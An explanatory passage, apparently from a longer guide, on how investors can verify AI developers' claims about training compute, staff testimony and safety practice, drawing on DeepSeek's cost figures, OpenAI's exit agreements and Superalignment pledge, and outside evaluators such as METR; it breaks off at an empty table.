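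A developer could fake a convincing power record by running pointless work on the chips, but it would have to rent them for the full 45 days at a total cost of $11 million, and it could train the model for the same money. Faking a few days of readings for a visit costs much less, so the reviewer should ask for readings from months before the fundraising began.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over training costs was mostly about what the figure covered. In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million.

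DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure became famous a month later, when its R1 model, built on V3, became popular around the world. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value. Many commentators compared DeepSeek's figure with the billions that American companies were spending.

DeepSeek's report stated that its $5.6 million figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek did not claim to have built its technology for that amount. The figure also excluded salaries, and it used an assumed rental price for the chips rather than their purchase price.

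The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and that its servers had cost well over $1 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. These claims could be right without DeepSeek's figure being wrong, because its figure covers one training run, while the claims concern a whole company's spending or another company's model. Both sources also call for some caution, because SemiAnalysis was estimating from outside and Amodei runs a competitor.

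The arithmetic supports DeepSeek. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The main run took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations per second, which is 35% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 17% in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. A good team could achieve this speed. Someone who put all 671 billion weights into the formula would get a speed six times the chips' 16-bit rating, and might wrongly accuse DeepSeek of lying.

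Outsiders can't confirm DeepSeek's reported chip-hours, even though the figure is possible. Anyone can count the released weights, but the figures for training tokens and chip-hours come only from DeepSeek. A less efficient team could have needed five million chip-hours to produce the same weights. In February 2025 DeepSeek also released several of the programs that made its training fast. Outsiders could run these, which made the reported speed more believable.

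When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had taken about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. The company also acknowledged for the first time that it owned some of Nvidia's older A100 chips and had used them for early experiments, which confirmed that the headline figures left out work on other chips. DeepSeek did not disclose its total cost, and no outsider has published an audit of its records.

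A reviewer with inside access to a model developer could learn much more from all its chip-hours over a year than from those of a single training run. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a run like DeepSeek-V3's would use about 3% of them. If the rest went to experiments that made the run possible, an investor who wants to repeat the success should budget for those too.

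### Compute as a sign of capability

Even a correct compute figure is a poor guide to how good a model is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

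A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov had estimated the compute of the Claude Opus 4 models partly from what it should cost to run them. After the announcement, Nesov halved the estimate from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used its chips more efficiently when serving customers, and so had inferred a larger model. Nesov also pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26.

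Kaplan's statement is a developer's claim about its own compute, and it makes the developer look efficient. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published which methods produced the gains or how much each contributed. But the company also wants to lower the legal threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10^25 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the company is probably not trying only to make itself look good.

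机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) relays Anthropic's scores for older models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a reviewer who ranked the two by pretraining loss would have put them in the wrong order. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, which the pretraining loss doesn't measure.

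A company's total spending is even less informative about any one model. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100 chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, it would cost $176 million, less than 2% of the quarter's spending.

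Compute matters to an investor because a developer with very few chips can't test many ideas at a useful size. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final training run.

### Records signed by the chips

If chips could sign records of their own work, a reviewer would depend much less on the developer's honesty. Part of this capability, called attestation, already exists. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. A reviewer sends the chip a new random number, and the chip returns it in a signed report, which the reviewer checks against the manufacturer's certificates. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old report.

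On current NVIDIA systems, the reports cover the type of chip, whether its protected mode is on, and the software on the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the software part as a signed measurement of what the machine loaded when it started. In protected mode, the hardware also encrypts data so that the owner of the building can't read it.

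Reports signed with 4,096 different keys would be strong evidence that the developer has access to 4,096 genuine chips. They wouldn't show who owns the chips, because rented chips sign reports the same way. They also wouldn't show how many operations the chips performed or which model they trained, unless the software on the machine recorded this and the reviewer trusted that software.

Signing across many chips has been slower to develop. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that the connections between H100 chips had no encryption of their own, and that no cloud provider yet offered the next generation, Blackwell, with the protection turned on. By August 2026, researchers were measuring Blackwell systems with encrypted connections. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer could verify the processors and the state of the chips, but not the program that manages the connections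 or the tables that direct data between chips. The protected groups it describes also contain at most eight chips, so the 70-billion-weight model would need 512 groups.

Nobody yet sells a chip with a trustworthy meter for its operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processors could combine their records and certify that a model took less than some total amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or the training method. A developer in DeepSeek's position would want this kind of proof. It would cover only the sealed chips, so a developer could still do undeclared work on older ones.

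The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's internal software can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would take another four years to become widespread. If they had started in 2026, it would be widespread by the early 2030s at best.

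Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, goes further by trying to connect the chips to a particular model. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would have to produce a training record that explains every fingerprint, and an inspector would check the record by rerunning parts of it. Shavit designed this for governments, which could also track every chip from the factory. An investor can't track chips that way, but could use the fingerprints to confirm that the chips the developer was billed for had trained the model in the data room.

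Verifying the location of chips is closer to practical use, because governments want to stop chip smuggling. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to locate advanced chips, by inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The US chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The bill had not become law as of November 2026. Location signals would help a reviewer examine a developer that keeps its chips in several distant data centres.

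Until better hardware is available, the cloud provider's software could sign the records instead. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform to which engineers submit the model, the data and the settings. The platform runs the training and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. The engineers never hold the signing key, so they can't alter a record without invalidating its signature. But a developer that runs the platform holds the key and can sign false records, so an investor should ask for the cloud provider to keep the key.

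## Reference calls with researchers

Compute records show what a developer's machines did, but rarely why a project failed or who had the idea behind a successful one, so the reviewer has to ask people who were there. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, venture firms that specialise in older companies called an average of 13 references per deal.

### Three groups of people to call

| Who | What they know | What they could gain | What they could lose |
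|---|---|---|---|
| People the company names | The main results and plans | A higher value for their shares, the founder's goodwill | The founder's goodwill |
| Current staff whom the reviewer finds | Daily work, recent failures | A higher value for their shares, or a problem finally fixed | Their job |
| Former staff | Events up to the day they left | A higher value for any shares they kept, or revenge | Their shares, or the cost of a lawsuit |

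A company can almost always name a few satisfied people. Suppose a developer has 50 staff, and ten of them think its main result is wrong. If the developer picks the references, the reviewer will probably speak to none of the ten. If the reviewer picks five staff at random, the chance of reaching at least one who thinks the result is wrong is 69%. Picking ten raises the chance to 92%.

The non-disclosure agreement may forbid the reviewer from contacting staff without the developer's consent. The reviewer can ask for that consent early, along with a full staff list from the payroll, and then choose whom to call. The developer will know who received a call, so the reviewer should call enough people that no remark can be traced to one of them. Former staff are easier to find, since most researchers list their past employers online.

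### What people can describe

Data rooms seldom contain reports on abandoned projects, but a researcher who spent five months on such a project will remember it. The researcher may also mention that the method in the pitch is the developer's fourth attempt at the same problem. This helps the reviewer judge how selectively the developer has reported its results.

Staff also know who did the work. A list of authors doesn't show who had the central idea. The reviewer can ask several people separately whom they would go to with a hard question about the method. If they all name someone who has left, the investor is paying for a team that may not be able to repeat its success.

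Usually, only people who were present can explain whether a safety objection changed a decision. The developer's records might show that a test ended on Tuesday and staff got access to the model on Wednesday, but not that somebody asked for a delay in between. People can also explain why colleagues left, though often secondhand.

### From an opinion to something checkable

Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices* reports that when Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said he had disagreed with its leaders over security, monitoring and other matters, and that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike was in a good position to know, but another senior employee could sincerely believe the opposite, and a reviewer who heard both would have no way to choose between them.

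The reviewer should ask the researcher to describe one specific incident. For example, a former employee might say that in March the safety team asked for two more weeks of testing and the head of product refused. They might add that the request is in the launch file and name an engineer who was at the meeting. The reviewer can then look for the request, check its date, and ask the engineer what happened at the meeting without repeating the former employee's account.

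Suppose we have an 80% chance of finding a matching request in the file if the story is true, and a 2% chance if it is false. Finding the request then has a likelihood ratio of 40, which is enough to verify that the team asked for more time. If the request is missing, the probability that the story is true falls from 50% to 17%. Neither result shows whether the head of product was wrong to refuse.

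Asking the developer for only that request would reveal who had talked, so it is safer to ask for every launch file from the first half of the year. The second witness also needs to be independent, because two friends who resigned together and have discussed the meeting ever since count for little more than one witness.

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Reference Checking in Federal Hiring* (2005) similarly advises employers to seek references from people who have observed the candidate's work and to ask them about specifics. It also found that some employers skip reference checks because they are emotionally committed to a candidate and don't want to hear anything bad, which is a risk for investors too.

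### Shares, secrets, friends and rivals

An engineer who owns 0.1% of a company valued at $5 billion has shares worth $5 million on paper. If a new investor is about to pay twice the old price per share, a frank answer that stops the deal would cost the engineer a paper gain of another $5 million. Many former employees keep the shares they have earned, so they have the same incentive to withhold criticism. Criticism from a shareholder is therefore much stronger evidence than praise.

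Researchers also owe their employer confidentiality, usually even after they leave. If a researcher describes an unpublished method to an investor, the developer can sue for disclosure of a trade secret, and even a weak suit is expensive to defend. A 2016 US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't cover disclosures to investors.

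The developer can remove much of this fear. The Merit Systems Protection Board notes that many organisations have job applicants sign a waiver so that former employers can talk about them. An investor can ask the developer to promise its current and former staff in writing that it won't sue them or cancel their shares over what they tell the reviewer. The developer would risk little by agreeing, because the reviewer has already signed a non-disclosure agreement.

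Bias from friendship and rivalry is harder to remove. Leading AI researchers often know one another, and many have worked with the founder or hope to. Others have joined a competitor and own its shares. The reviewer should ask every reference about these ties and give the most weight to facts that hurt the reference's own side.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees ever to criticise the company, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Vox, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares or similar units they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

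Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

Within a week, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. It wrote to them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message, and that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

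Under an agreement like this, silence from former staff is very weak evidence that a developer has no serious problem. Suppose that if there were such a problem, all former staff would know about it, and each would independently have a 60% chance of mentioning it to a reviewer if free to speak, but only a 5% chance under the agreement. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that there is no such problem calls three of them, and none mentions one. The reviewer's confidence rises to 94% if they were free to speak, but only to 54% if they were under the agreement.

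A reviewer should ask each former employee whether any agreement limits what they can say. Someone who must keep an agreement's existence secret can't admit to it, but may hesitate to deny it. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* records that at least one former OpenAI employee said publicly that he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations" to the company. The reviewer should also ask the developer for every version of its exit agreement, and for a warranty that no others exist.

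### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. Under the text at FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law's safety rules, or retaliate against them for doing so. These employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include investors.

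The law also covers few developers, because it applies only to those that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model or have started such a run. In January 2026, the only publicly known ones were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A small laboratory with a promising method may be far below that threshold.

Only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents get special protection for reporting dangers. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false benchmark score wouldn't qualify. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, including fraud, to the authorities, but it doesn't protect someone who tells an investor instead.

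Neither law protects contractors, although LawAI notes that developers often use them for safety testing. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a leading developer. An employee's own lawsuit could cost the company much more. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

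SB 53 may help an investor more through the records it creates. A developer covered by the law with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Each quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. An investor can ask to see these records, with identifying details removed, and compare them with what former staff describe. A laboratory with no revenue doesn't have to run such a channel.

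### How well references predict performance

Researchers have studied references mostly in hiring. Sullivan, a writer on recruitment, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Aamodt and Williams that found a correlation of 0.29 between references and later job performance, after statistical corrections. At that correlation, a candidate with better-than-average references has about a 59% chance of being a better-than-average performer. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so a good reference is only slightly more informative than the stage-managed demonstration, which had a ratio of 1.19.

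A 2014 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones found that letters of recommendation weakly predicted how students would do, and usually added little to predictions based on test scores and grades. Letters did help a little in predicting which graduate students would finish their degrees, perhaps because they contain information about motivation. Most of the analyses combined only five or six studies, so the estimates are imprecise (NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014)).

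Better questions seem to make reference calls more useful. *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, recommends asking about every applicant in the same way and rating the answers on a standard scale. A reviewer can ask each of a developer's researchers the same ten questions, which makes contradictions easier to notice.

These findings apply only partly to judging a company. They concern how well one person will do a job, and QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020) found no meta-analysis that linked reference checks to any other outcome. A company can also fail because a competitor was faster or money ran out, which no colleague could have predicted. A developer's staff may also gain millions when a deal closes, whereas a former manager usually gains nothing when an applicant is hired.

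But a reviewer can also ask factual questions that several people can answer, such as "Did the large run in April fail?" These are easier than an employer's questions, such as "Is she a good engineer?", which require judgment. If the people answering have no reason to lie, their factual answers are probably much more reliable than a correlation of 0.29 suggests.

### Why Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence

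Investors often treat a senior departure as a warning. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and its first chief executive, left on June 29, 2025 and joined Meta. Sutskever became chief executive and announced the change on July 3. At least six explanations fit the public facts, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Public evidence that fits | What would help to test it |
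|---|---|---|
| Meta made a very attractive offer | Weeks of reports about talks with Mark Zuckerberg; Meta also gained a stake in Gross's venture business | The date and terms of the offer |
| He waited until some shares vested | He left about a year after SSI's founding | His vesting schedule |
| He wanted to build products | SSI had none | His work at Meta; what he told colleagues beforehand |
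| He disagreed about selling SSI | SSI had reportedly just rejected a bid from Meta | Board minutes and votes |
| His part of the work was finished | Sutskever wrote that his time there had "been winding down" | When he began handing over his duties |
| The research was going badly | Nothing specific | Results from that spring; whether researchers left too |

*Ilya Sutskever will lead Safe Superintelligence following his CEO’s exit* (Zeff, 2025) includes the reports of talks with Zuckerberg. They make Meta's offer the best-supported explanation for where Gross went, but he may have had other reasons to start looking. TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross officially departs SSI; Ilya Sutskever takes sole CEO role* (2025) reports the idea about shares as speculation. Start-ups often give employees no shares until they have worked for a year, but founders may have different terms. Even if the speculation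 is right, it explains only when he left.

Public farewells are little help. Gross wrote that SSI's future was very bright and "I expect miracles to follow", according to Calcalist's *"I expect miracles": Gross hails Safe Superintelligence's future as he joins Meta*. He had good reason to be polite whatever he thought, especially if he kept shares. Sutskever's phrase "winding down", from a message in Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors*, suggests that Gross left gradually, but Sutskever needed to reassure the staff and investors he was writing to.

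Suppose that, given what Meta was offering, an outsider thought Gross was 25% likely to leave by then if the research was going well and 35% likely if it was going badly. His departure would lower the outsider's belief that the research was going well from 50% to 42%. Departures by several researchers from one project would be more informative, though a competitor may simply have hired the whole team.

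A reviewer who reached Gross could learn a lot about SSI's fundraising and Meta's bid, but probably less about the experiments, because the technical team reported to Sutskever. Gross's knowledge would also be out of date. Five months after Gross left, Sutskever was still saying that researchers did not know how to build what should replace current methods. If the work Nvidia examined in July 2026 was done after Gross left, he could not have seen it, so even proof that he left because the research was failing would be weak evidence about what Nvidia saw.

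## Claims about safety and internal practice

Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be safe, so outsiders want to know whether the company works carefully as well as whether its research is good. Some may be reassured by Nvidia's investment, reasoning that Nvidia's engineers inspected the company and that Nvidia would not have invested if they had found carelessness.

Applied to developers in general, this argument requires five premises to be true: reviewers see a developer's internal practices, they would recognise bad ones, the investor cares about them, the investor can do something about them, and good practices continue after the deal. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

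### From an investor's review to a safer company

An investor's reviewer can ask for board minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff, whereas most outside evaluators get only an ordinary user's access. The reviewer's view of internal practice is still limited, because reviewers mostly examine what determines the price of the investment and have little time for anything else. Safety practice is also a pattern over many months, so a reviewer who watches a team test one model doesn't learn whether the team tested the previous three.

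Experts can recognise a weak safety argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report, along with material that Anthropic had not published. In the report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that an internal survey about use of the model was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

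Reviews like this are METR's main work, though, and an engineer who can spot an impossible training speed may never have tested a model for dangerous abilities. The standards are also unsettled. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But even with extensive private data, they could say only that it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

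Investors have a reason to care about safety, because a bad accident could wipe out their shares. But they can't lose more than those shares are worth, and other people bear the rest of the damage. Suppose an investor owns $1 billion of a developer's shares, and a precaution would cost the investor $50 million by delaying a product. The precaution would remove a 1% chance of an accident that bankrupts the developer and does $100 billion of damage to everyone else. On average, it would save other people $1 billion but the investor only $10 million, so the investor would do better financially without it. The investor's interests are closer to the public's for ordinary failures, such as a leak of customer data, because the company pays for much of that damage.

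An investor can act on a bad finding most easily before the deal closes, by refusing to invest or by attaching conditions, though a founder with another offer can reject those conditions. Investors may still have influence after the deal closes, but they can use it for purposes other than acting on the finding. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, large investors pressed for his return. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The investors were protecting the company's value, and they may have been right that it would otherwise have collapsed. Most of the directors who had questioned Altman's candour lost their seats.

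Good practice can outlast a deal if it is part of the daily routine, with trained staff and software that blocks a launch until tests are complete. It can also disappear quickly. A reviewer who visited OpenAI in October 2023 would have found a team working on the control of very powerful AI, co-led by a co-founder of the company. Seven months later, OpenAI had disbanded it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, but an investor can't take back money that the developer has already spent.

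### OpenAI's 20% pledge

That team was called Superalignment. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and its task was to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, although the team's total use had never come close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, but Leike had just written publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

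OpenAI's promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20,000 chips running for all four years, which is 80,000 chip-years of computing. It could also have meant a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years, which is 20,000 chip-years. Fortune's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the end. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the computing at the end, it could not yet have broken the promise when it disbanded the team that was supposed to use the chips, within ten months of making it.

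Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had much more to do. That summer, after five US senators asked about the pledge, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant this. That reading fits poorly with the original announcement, which was about solving the problem of controlling superintelligence. The wider pledge is also much easier to satisfy, because the share depends on what the company labels as safety work.

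A reviewer could have exposed the problem in the autumn of 2023 by asking only for the chip-hours the team had used each month since July, which the scheduler would have recorded. If usage was low, the reviewer could have asked for the budget for the remaining years, because a company that plans to deliver most of the computing in the fourth year should have written that down. Records of the team's refused requests for chips would have been the most revealing, since they would show that the team wanted the chips and could have used them.

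### What OpenAI's directors knew

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. She said the directors therefore could not know how well those processes worked.

Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Altman misinformed OpenAI's board about a safety review. In the winter of 2022, he told the board that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the safety board reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this to *The New York Times*, then confirmed it after the *Times* article appeared.

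Bret Taylor, who became chairman of OpenAI's board after the crisis, said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted the dismissal. This conclusion doesn't contradict Toner, because directors can receive wrong information about safety checks and still dismiss a chief executive over a wider loss of trust.

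Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later produced sworn evidence. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also said much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so the two are not independent witnesses. In her deposition, shown at the 2026 trial, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department had excused a new model from the safety board's review. Altman testified at the same trial that he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

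A reviewer could have found all of these problems by comparing two lists. One would contain every model and feature that reached users, including in partners' trials, with dates. The other would contain the safety board's decisions. Any launch without an earlier approval would need an explanation, and if the explanation was that a lawyer had waived the review, the reviewer could ask the lawyer. The first list should come partly from Microsoft, because OpenAI's own launch records might have left out a trial that Microsoft ran.

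Once Toner had the documents, she needed no special skill to recognise that the statement about the three enhancements was false. Knowing that she needed to ask was harder. The directors had legal rights to information and served for years, but still missed things that an investor's reviewer would have had only a few weeks to find.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an outside examination of a developer deserves. At each higher level, the auditors rely less on what the company tells them. The costs below are rough estimates.

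| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | An interface to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
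| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs; compute records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips; collusion among several parties |
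| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable within months, and called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The obstacles are partly technical. AAL-3 requires a complete account of the developer's computing, cryptographic proof of which training runs used it, and software that detects undisclosed runs. AAL-4 also requires chips that can certify their own work, which don't yet exist in the necessary form. Auditors would also destroy a sample of chips to check for tampering.

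The other part is organisational. An AAL-3 audit needs several accredited firms that can commit to years of work, funding from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. At AAL-4, several teams would check the developer independently of one another, probably with government involvement. The paper's guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

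A typical investor's review falls below AAL-1 on safety. The reviewer may have some AAL-2 access, such as compute records and interviews with engineers, but seldom uses it to examine safety. The reviewer also usually runs no tests for dangerous abilities, which are the core of an AAL-1 audit. A few days of reading policies and asking the founder about them would not qualify. Nvidia's engineers could have gone further at Safe Superintelligence, but neither company has said that they examined safety.

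Investors are also not independent in the usual sense. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they examine, and an investor is about to own some. But the developer doesn't pay the investor's reviewer, so the reviewer doesn't risk losing a fee by reporting problems.

Time is a bigger obstacle to better due diligence than cost. An investor putting in $1 billion could commission an AAL-2 audit for about 0.1% of that, but the audit would take months, and the Nvidia deal reportedly came together within weeks. The investor could start the audit before signing and make a later payment depend on the result.

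### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside two large developers, with more access to safety practices than most investors would think to ask for. That September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

#### METR at Anthropic

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some sensitive findings to be redacted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the first assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the work of the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal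 data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

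The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's word for the conclusion, instead of Anthropic's. An investor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement could ask the developer for the full version.

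The access revealed uncertainty that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its best estimate just below two and said that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the company was. A reviewer can look for the same discrepancy by comparing a developer's pitch with what it told its own board about the same subject.

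Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has also published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could send METR's staff away, which a bank can't do to its government supervisors.

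After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

#### Four groups at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups may publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

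| Group | What it examines | Access | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|---|
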